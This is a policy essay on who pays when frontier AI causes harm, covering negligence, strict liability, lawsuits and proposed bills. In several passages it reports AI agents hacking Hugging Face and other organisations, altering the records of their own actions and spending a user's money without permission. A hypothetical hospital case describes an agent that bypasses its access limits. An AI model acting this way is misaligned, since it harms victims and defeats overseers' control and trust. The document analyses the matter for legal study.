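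A shortage of evaluators could do as much damage as a lack of independence. Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms are qualified to inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make such a shortage more likely, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Government examiners could fill some of the gap. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts a larger role for private evaluators once a healthy market exists, but insists that the government always keep the authority to act when they fail.

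### How far the aviation comparison holds

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulation. American law regulates these three products differently. Carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design, and a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Manufacturers of aircraft and drugs therefore have to prove that their products are safe, and if the regulator does nothing, the products stay off the market.

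Anthropic's draft bill reversed the FAA's burden of proof. A developer could release its model unless the government persuaded a judge that catastrophe was near. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI less power than even the car regulator has. Amodei's fifth principle comes closest to aviation regulation, because a developer whose model crossed a threshold would need the required safeguards before it could go ahead.

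The comparison with aviation works well for what happens after something goes wrong. Airlines and manufacturers have to report serious problems, independent investigators publish their findings, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of a type without going to court first. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. Aviation also shows the risk of relying on evaluators who aren't independent, since the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.

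The comparison with aviation works less well for testing before release. Aircraft engineers try to limit failures that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion flight hours, and they can estimate whether a design meets that target from the known failure rates of its parts. AI developers have no comparable figures for their models. Certifying a new airliner also takes years, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months. Some of OpenAI's agents have also altered the records of what they had done, which an aircraft cannot do to its flight recorder.

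The biggest difference between aircraft and AI is when the danger begins. An airliner in a hangar threatens nobody outside it, so regulators can sensibly focus on when it starts to carry passengers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not serving customers. If a company's most dangerous models are the ones it has not released, certifying models for release comes too late. Regulation then has to cover training and internal use, which Amodei's June proposal hardly touched. Limits on handling dangerous material in laboratories may be a better precedent for such rules than anything in aviation. Amodei acknowledged in June that AI might one day be less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and that the rules would then have to be more aggressive.

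## Who pays under current law when an advanced model causes harm?

The victim bears the cost of harm from an AI model unless a court orders someone else to pay or the developer settles. Congress has not decided who should pay, so the answer mostly depends on state tort law. A victim can try to hold a developer liable under three doctrines: negligence, product liability, and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a study in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers today. The best-known lawsuits have settled or are still at an early stage, so judges have ruled mainly on which claims may continue.

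### Negligence

To win, an injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of injury the law compensates. Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the victim need not be a customer. The duty covers how a developer builds, stores and releases a model, so a victim could sue over a botched internal test or a theft of model weights.

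A plaintiff can prove carelessness without explaining how a neural network produced a particular sentence. Courts judge a carmaker by its policies, its cars' accident record and its decisions about what to sell, and Ramakrishnan argues that they can judge AI developers in much the same way. Expert witnesses may be harder to find, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. To make carelessness easier to prove, he would extend a rule that courts already apply to some accidents. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer carelessness from the fall alone. He would allow the same inference when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or encourages a user to commit suicide.

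Causation is hard to prove because the victim must link the injury to the developer's carelessness, not just to the model. If a developer skips a week of safety tests and its model later gives someone fatal medical advice, the family must show that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks models are so opaque that many claims will fail at this point. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving victims, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. Ramakrishnan is right about the history, but judges can choose not to relax the requirement, so a family deciding whether to sue can't count on it.

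In the attack on the power company, the developer would argue that the criminal was to blame. But courts sometimes make a careless organisation pay for a crime it made possible. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard it against a thief who might kill people with it. Courts are much more reluctant when a company sells something ordinary and useful. Car dealers, for instance, do not have to check that their customers have valid licences. Some thieves will learn programming from a model that teaches it well, and Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should pay for that alone. A model that broke into grid software during its developer's tests is closer to the anthrax case, and the test results would make it hard for the developer to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

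Negligence law also protects people much better against physical injury and property damage than against purely financial loss. After the blackout, the patient whose ventilator stopped could claim, and so could a factory with wrecked machines, but an online shop that only lost a day's sales probably could not. AI agents that handle money will cause much purely financial harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) noted that OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent a user's money without permission. Ramakrishnan points out that if a developer's carelessness led an AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim against anyone. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to such cases.

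### Product liability

Under product liability, the victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Lawsuits over AI mostly allege a defective design or a failure to warn. Some courts judge a design by whether its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer alternative, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, so a company can be liable even if it was careful.

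A lawsuit from October 2026 shows how a victim might prove that a safer design was available. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she could stop taking her seizure medication. Her parents' lawyers point out that under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice carries less weight. The complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, states that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The copyright rule is good evidence that OpenAI could have built a stricter model. A court might also have to weigh what other users would lose, since more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

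Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product. A federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products. A California state judge held that such platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

Even if every court agreed that models are products, product liability would cover only those that a company sells or distributes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased research model, so product liability probably would not apply to them. It also would not apply if a spy stole a model from its developer and used it to attack someone. Negligence law could cover both cases.

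### Strict liability

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes, however careful they were. Courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that create a large, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The victim must still prove that the activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

The difference between negligence and strict liability is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a $20 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $100 million a year to $50 million. The developer would be negligent to omit the safeguard, because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm for $20 million. If courts apply each rule accurately, the developer can expect these yearly costs, in millions of dollars:

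| | Safeguard | Expected harm | Developer's total under negligence | Developer's total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With the safeguard | 20 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to install the safeguard. Some accidents will still happen, and the remaining $50 million of expected harm falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to take precautions that only its engineers know about. Under negligence, a victim would have to discover such a precaution before accusing the developer of omitting it.

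The choice of rule can also decide whether the model stays on the market. If the model earns $40 million a year before these costs, the developer makes $20 million under negligence and keeps offering it. Under strict liability, the developer loses $30 million and would withdraw the model. If nobody else benefits from the model, withdrawal is the right result, because the model costs society $70 million a year and produces only $40 million. But if its users gain another $60 million beyond what they pay, the benefits exceed the costs and withdrawal is a mistake.

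Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it could make developers hold back useful AI. A chatbot that helps doctors with diagnoses could save many lives, but its developer would collect only a small part of that value and would have to pay for every fatal mistake. Defenders of strict liability answer that governments can subsidise useful AI. He replies that even a heavily subsidised company would still save money by making its model refuse risky medical questions, so the subsidy would have to reward particular answers, which no legislature is likely to manage.

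Weil argues that negligence law does not cover dangers that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model could itself be negligent, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He seems to be right about the law, but it is probably easier to persuade a jury that a company skipped a test than that it should never have sold a product millions of people use.

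### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that developers' own descriptions of their models fit the doctrine of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. They describe models that are rapidly getting better at hacking and safeguards that are bound to be imperfect, so some danger remains however careful everyone is. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. He would let victims recover the full amount from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, similarly compares AI to dynamite and to a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites a neighbour.

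Courts would have to extend the doctrine to agree. It mainly covers physical harm, as Porcaro concedes, whereas hackers often steal data or money. Courts have also generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, so gun makers have avoided liability under it. Training a frontier model is uncommon because few companies can afford it, but dangerous abilities are spreading to cheaper models and may not stay uncommon. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). A state legislature could impose it by statute.

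A legislature would then have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Designing a new pathogen clearly qualifies, but finding software flaws is harder to classify because defenders need the same skill to repair them. Ramakrishnan argues that any sensible line would depend on how risky and how useful an ability is, which a negligence case would examine anyway.

Strict liability would be a particular problem for developers of open models, who cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after release. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that it could curtail open development and might not work. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes would rather do the work itself. But open release can also help a developer avoid liability. A company that runs a model on its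 own servers can keep records of who used it for what, whereas the victim of an attack with a downloaded model may never learn which model the attacker used. Strict liability could therefore encourage open release in the cases where it is most dangerous. Under negligence, the choice to release the weights would itself count against a careless developer.

The effect on safety research is also uncertain. When Anthropic searched its old test records and disclosed break-ins by its models, it created evidence that victims could use against the company. A company that never looks has less to disclose, and a jury is less likely to find that it knew about a danger and ignored it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for AI because so much of what the public knows about the risks comes from the companies. Any liability rule discourages companies from looking to some degree, though regulators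 can reduce this effect by requiring them to look.

### Harms too large to pay for

A firm worth $200 billion that causes $2 trillion in harm can pay at most a tenth of it. This weakens deterrence as well as compensation. If the chance of the disaster is 1%, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the firm expects to lose only $2 billion. It would save money by forgoing a $3 billion safeguard that eliminated the danger.

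The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability because a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer can absorb. Most developers could not pay for that much damage either, so strict liability would have less effect on such disasters, which are the institute's main concern, than on smaller harms.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better for very large harms because a company can escape liability by being careful. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion and a possible disaster costing $200 billion. It can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The table shows what each choice would cost, in millions of dollars, if a court treated the advanced regime as reasonable care:

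| Regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Firm's total under strict liability | Firm's total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 205 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the basic regime is cheapest for the firm, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $5 billion whatever it does. Under negligence, the advanced regime is cheapest. This only partly supports his argument. The comprehensive regime would be best for society, and he suggests that negligence would give the firm a significant incentive to adopt that too. But if a court required that regime, a firm that cared only about money would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy, since $60 million is less than $200 million.

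Compulsory insurance could help by making the firm pay for risks in advance. In the earlier example, the safeguard would halve a fair yearly premium from $100 million to $50 million. Even a developer with no assets to lose would then have a reason to spend $20 million on the safeguard. But insurers need to know how likely an accident is and who would be responsible for it. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that insurers struggle with foreseeability and causation as much as courts do. Insurance payouts would also be too small to cover a catastrophe. American nuclear plants must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. Even with $100 billion of cover, the firm worth $200 billion could pay only 15% of a $2 trillion loss.

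Weil would make developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. He would let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, as AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes them, and courts would add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer risked. Suppose an AI agent does $50 million of damage, and one in every thousand such incidents would grow into a $2 trillion catastrophe. If that catastrophe happened, the firm worth $200 billion would leave $1.8 trillion of the damage unpaid. If courts instead spread this amount over the thousand smaller incidents, each would cost the firm an extra $1.8 billion, which it could afford.

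Weil (2024) acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. In this example they would be 36 times that compensation. The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate the one-in-a-thousand figure. If a jury guessed one in a hundred, the firm would owe ten times as much. The remedy also depends on smaller incidents happening first, and a model might cause a catastrophe without any.

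Ramakrishnan suggests legislators could make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent investigators. Directors may fear losing their houses more than shareholders fear losing an investment. But he doubts any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that independent experts need legal authority to check developers' work before harm occurs. In 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

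### Lawsuits over deaths and violence

The first important ruling came in a case against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let Garcia's product liability claims go ahead but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Conway was not ready to accept this, writing that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*.

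Conway's decision was a preliminary ruling by a trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it. No appeals court reviewed it, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The settlements were still not final and the families had received no money from them, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*. The company put its debts at between $50 million and $100 million (Vesti.bg's *Фалира стартъп за ИИ, оценяван на милиард долара*), while Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license its technology. If creditors had only that money to share, they would receive between 20 and 40 cents for each dollar owed, before legal costs. The company became unable to pay its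 debts without a catastrophe, and lawsuits were only part of the cause. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and also blamed the price of computing power and staff, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The families may do better than the other creditors because Google, which can afford to pay, is also a party to the settlements.

OpenAI faces more lawsuits than Character.AI did, and Axios counted a dozen in August 2026. The plaintiffs generally combine negligence, product liability and wrongful death claims, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI disputes both carelessness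 and causation, replying that it tested the model thoroughly and that Raine was already mentally ill. *For All Issues So Triable* calls the complaint well reasoned and says it clearly links a death to a frontier developer's actions. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Two other cases concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in a California state court. OpenAI argued that the state case was grounds to dismiss the federal one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible. The mother's case may matter more to future victims because she was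 not the one using the chatbot.

Suits over mass shootings test whether an AI developer is liable for a user's crime. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In seven suits over another shooting, OpenAI had flagged the user months earlier but saw no imminent threat, according to AI CERTs' *AI Legal Liability Tested in OpenAI Shooting Lawsuits*. The plaintiffs say the company should have warned someone, as a therapist sometimes must. The flag makes it much harder for OpenAI to argue that the violence was unforeseeable, but a court that relied on it too heavily would give companies a reason to stop monitoring users for threats.

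Under a 2025 California law, a developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. Sam Nelson's parents rely on this law in a May 2026 suit against OpenAI. Nelson, who was 19, died of an overdose after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice on combining drugs. In their complaint, quoted in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), his parents claim that OpenAI must pay if they prove that its product harmed him. This overstates the law's effect, because they must still prove that the design was defective or that the company was careless.

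Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, as National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) reported.

### Lawsuits over AI agents

Cases about what AI agents do on their own are newer, and no court is known to have ruled on who is responsible. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in California over the breach of Hugging Face. LASST's central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI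 agents hacking again*).

LASST relies on California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws instead of negligence. Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, has not joined the lawsuit. LASST says it can sue because it spent staff time and money responding to the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. A judge may well reject that argument before considering what the agents did. Another obstacle is that the anti-hacking law applies to people who break in knowingly, and OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week.

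Uthmeier has separately asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face breach and attacks on other organisations. He wants a judge to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by an outside party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. This would give one state court a power that Congress has not given any federal agency. The suit alleges several dozen hacks by OpenAI's agents, including attempts on two federal agencies, but a judge might still hesitate to use such a broad power.

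If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have unusually good evidence of carelessness and causation. OpenAI had left its monitoring software off during the tests, and it estimates that the current version would have raised the alarm in time. The agents took passwords and some private data and used up a good deal of Hugging Face's staff time. But because they injured nobody and apparently destroyed no equipment, OpenAI might owe nothing for these losses under ordinary negligence rules.

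## What liability rules have companies and lawmakers proposed?

OpenAI has twice supported protecting AI developers who meet certain conditions from lawsuits. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and several Democrats want to make developers easier to sue. Anthropic would leave existing liability law much as it is and add safety regulation. By December 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal proposals, and the state bill that would have protected developers most had stalled.

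### OpenAI's changing position

In its March 13, 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies would keep the government informed about the capabilities and risks of AI, and the government would share classified intelligence about threats. Participating companies would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

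It isn't clear which lawsuits OpenAI had in mind. Its only example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and it complained of uncertainty from "some state-based liability regimes". It was probably asking for relief from new state AI statutes more than from ordinary negligence claims, though its use of the word "including" meant the request could cover both. Its main argument was competition with China. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills in 2025, and OpenAI argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

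In April 2026 OpenAI supported a much more specific liability shield, Illinois bill SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham had filed in February. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill, according to PPC Land (2026). She warned against inconsistent state rules and said state laws could work if they helped bring about a harmonised federal system.

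In its June 2 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI called for liability rules that "preserve accountability for severe harms" and do not provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This looks like a retreat from its support for SB 3444, which had stalled eleven days earlier, but perhaps only a partial one. The Illinois bill's liability shield was conditional, so OpenAI could support a similar bill again and argue that it was not a blanket safe harbor.

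### How the Illinois shield would have worked

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defines these as harms that a frontier model causes or materially enables, and that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

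A model would count as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or its computing cost exceeded $100 million. The cost test would cover some expensive models below the compute threshold in the three state acts. Under this proposal, the wider definition would have given more companies protection, whereas in a safety law it would put duties on more companies.

A developer could use the shield if it met three conditions:

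1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A reckless company knows about a serious risk and ignores it, whereas a merely careless one may not have noticed the risk.
2. It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a report at the time of release that summarised its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

The protocol would have covered mostly the same topics as the safety plans in the three state acts, and the company would again choose the tests and the acceptable level of risk. The company could redact trade secrets, and nobody outside it would have to check its work. The second condition also covers only what the developer does "prior to the release", so, read literally, it would let a company stop monitoring its model the day after launch and keep the liability shield.

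A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. Several American companies had already signed the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been under federal testing agreements since 2024, so these companies might have gained the shield without doing much new.

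Under SB 3444, a developer could have been liable for a smaller harm but not for a larger one. Suppose a model acting alone does $900 million of damage because its developer was careless. The developer could owe the full amount, because the harm is too small to count as critical under the bill. If the same carelessness did $1 billion of damage, the developer would owe nothing. Bankruptcy already weakens the deterrent effect of liability for the largest disasters, and SB 3444 would have removed most of the deterrent that remained.

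Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the protection it offered, because developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for recklessness. Two law professors made more precise criticisms in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior of Drexel University said intent and recklessness are not the usual legal standard for companies doing highly dangerous things. Gabriel Weil said developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

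Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reported. The policy director of Secure AI, a project that opposed the shield, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. A question worded that way would leave out the bill's conditions, so opposition to the bill itself may be lower.

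SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, its last committee deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official bill record, *SB3444* (2026). SB 315, the frontier safety law that Illinois enacted in July, contains no such shield.

### Anthropic's position

In April 2026 Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported a rival bill, SB 3261. The rival bill would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). A developer that violated its plan would have broken the law, whereas under SB 3444 it would only have lost its protection from lawsuits. SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, Munis reported. The Illinois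 Senate sent SB 3261 to the same committee as SB 3444 in February, but SB 315 became law instead.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden some state safety laws but not the rules that let victims sue. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", in a statement that thezvi reproduced. Common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, includes most of negligence law. Cimino added that the draft's thresholds for halting a model do not absolve companies of liability, so victims of an accident too small to meet those thresholds could still sue.

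In a November passage from his second essay on pacing, quoted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that developers should pay for harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. He also disagreed with people who think liability alone can make AI safe.

This is roughly what negligence law already requires, so Amodei was asking Congress to keep the law as it is, not to make developers pay more. He also wanted courts to divide responsibility according to fault, which could cost victims a lot of money. If a jury decided that a hacker was 70% to blame for an attack and the developer 30%, the developer would pay only 30% of the damages. The victims would have to collect the rest from the hacker, who probably couldn't pay and might be in another country.

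Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, is one of the people Amodei disagrees with. In Townhall's *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026), Glock argues that there may be no need for a new regulator if companies have to pay for the harm they do. A developer whose model knocked out a power plant would pay for the blackout, and nobody would have to decide in advance which models were acceptable. But Glock accepts that there is no tort case without actual damage, and he applied this to the Hugging Face breach. A regulator could have responded to the breach by requiring better monitoring, so Amodei is more convincing on this point.

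The other large developers have taken less specific positions on liability. PPC Land describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two most prominent developers with declared positions on SB 3444, although its liability shield would probably have protected Google, Meta and xAI too. Microsoft, which develops AI and sells other companies' models, has not proposed a detailed liability rule either. Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft may prefer to let OpenAI take the criticism for seeking the shield, but it is hard to tell what they want from their silence.

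### Proposals in Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the most limited liability shield in her 2025 RISE Act. The bill would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model at work. According to PYMNTS, the developer would first have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes what the model can do and where it tends to fail. If a doctor carelessly relied on an AI tool that missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

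The RISE Act is based on the idea that a professional who knows a model's limits can check its answers. This argument is strongest when the professional has better judgment than the model. It becomes less convincing as models improve, because a doctor may not be able to spot a mistake by a system that usually outperforms doctors. The Act would not affect most of the current lawsuits against OpenAI, because the users in those cases were ordinary members of the public.

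Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, took the opposite approach in the AI LEAD Act of September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. This would settle a question on which courts disagree. The bill would also let victims sue under federal law, and a developer could be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn. State law would still apply unless it conflicted with the federal act, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

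The bill might also cover models that a company never sells. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer to include anyone who designs a covered product for their own commercial use. Ordinary product liability probably would not have applied to the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face, but this definition could cover such a model. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The parts it quoted are less drastic than that, because they make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, as negligence law already does.

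Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, went further in her March 2026 discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would expose developers to claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Victims could recover for financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury, which would help the online shop that lost a day's sales in the blackout. If a developer and a business using its model both contributed to the harm, victims could collect the full amount from either, whereas under Amodei's rule each would pay only its own share.

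Hawley later turned to AI agents, saying in a *Washington Post* article and at a Senate hearing in late September 2026 that companies should pay when they design agents recklessly, and users should pay when they deploy them recklessly. MeriTalk reported that his example was an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that his position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the White House Accord because companies could stop being "morally bound", according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

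The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is tougher on developers than Hawley's speeches were. A person who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

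"Had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms, so a developer could be liable without being reckless. This would greatly change the main federal hacking law, which lets victims sue hackers but bars suits over negligently designed software. Murphy emphasised that executives could also go to prison. Criminal punishment for something close to carelessness is unusual, and prosecutors might hesitate to seek it unless the harm was serious.

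On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Third parties are those who never agreed to the developer's terms, such as Hugging Face or a patient in a hospital that an agent attacks. How much the draft would help them depends on whether it changes what they have to prove or only confirms that they can sue.

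All these federal bills and drafts will have to start again in January 2027, because pending bills lapse when a Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they are preparing bills on liability and testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Their bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. On September 14, Trump said existing authorities provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

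The White House's March 2026 recommendations ask Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law, but they contain no general shield like the one in Illinois. "Penalising" could mean only fines and prosecutions, or it could include damages that a state court awards to a victim. If it includes damages, the power company could not sue the developer under state law after a criminal used the developer's model to help attack the company, even if the developer had been careless. The recommendation would have much less effect when an agent breaks the law on its own, because no third party has misused it.

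### Who would pay for a hospital disaster?

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to maintain the computers of several hundred hospitals. The agent can't finish a task with the access it has, so, without instructions, it bypasses its access restrictions and disables the hospitals' systems. This destroys equipment and data worth $1.5 billion.

The agent's developer had published its safety protocol and report, and had followed the protocol before release. But it had not tested, as a reasonable developer would have, what the agent does when it lacks permission to finish a task. The developer was careless but not reckless, because it did not know about the danger. In this example, the victims can prove all this, and the software company did nothing wrong.

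The table shows what the developer would owe, in billions of dollars, under each rule by itself. It also shows what the developer would owe if it had been careful or reckless instead.

| Rule | Careful developer | Careless developer | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Amodei's rule | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recklessness standard in Hawley's speeches | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
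| Hawley and Murphy's bill | 0 | 1.5 if it had reason to know that the agent could hack | 1.5 |
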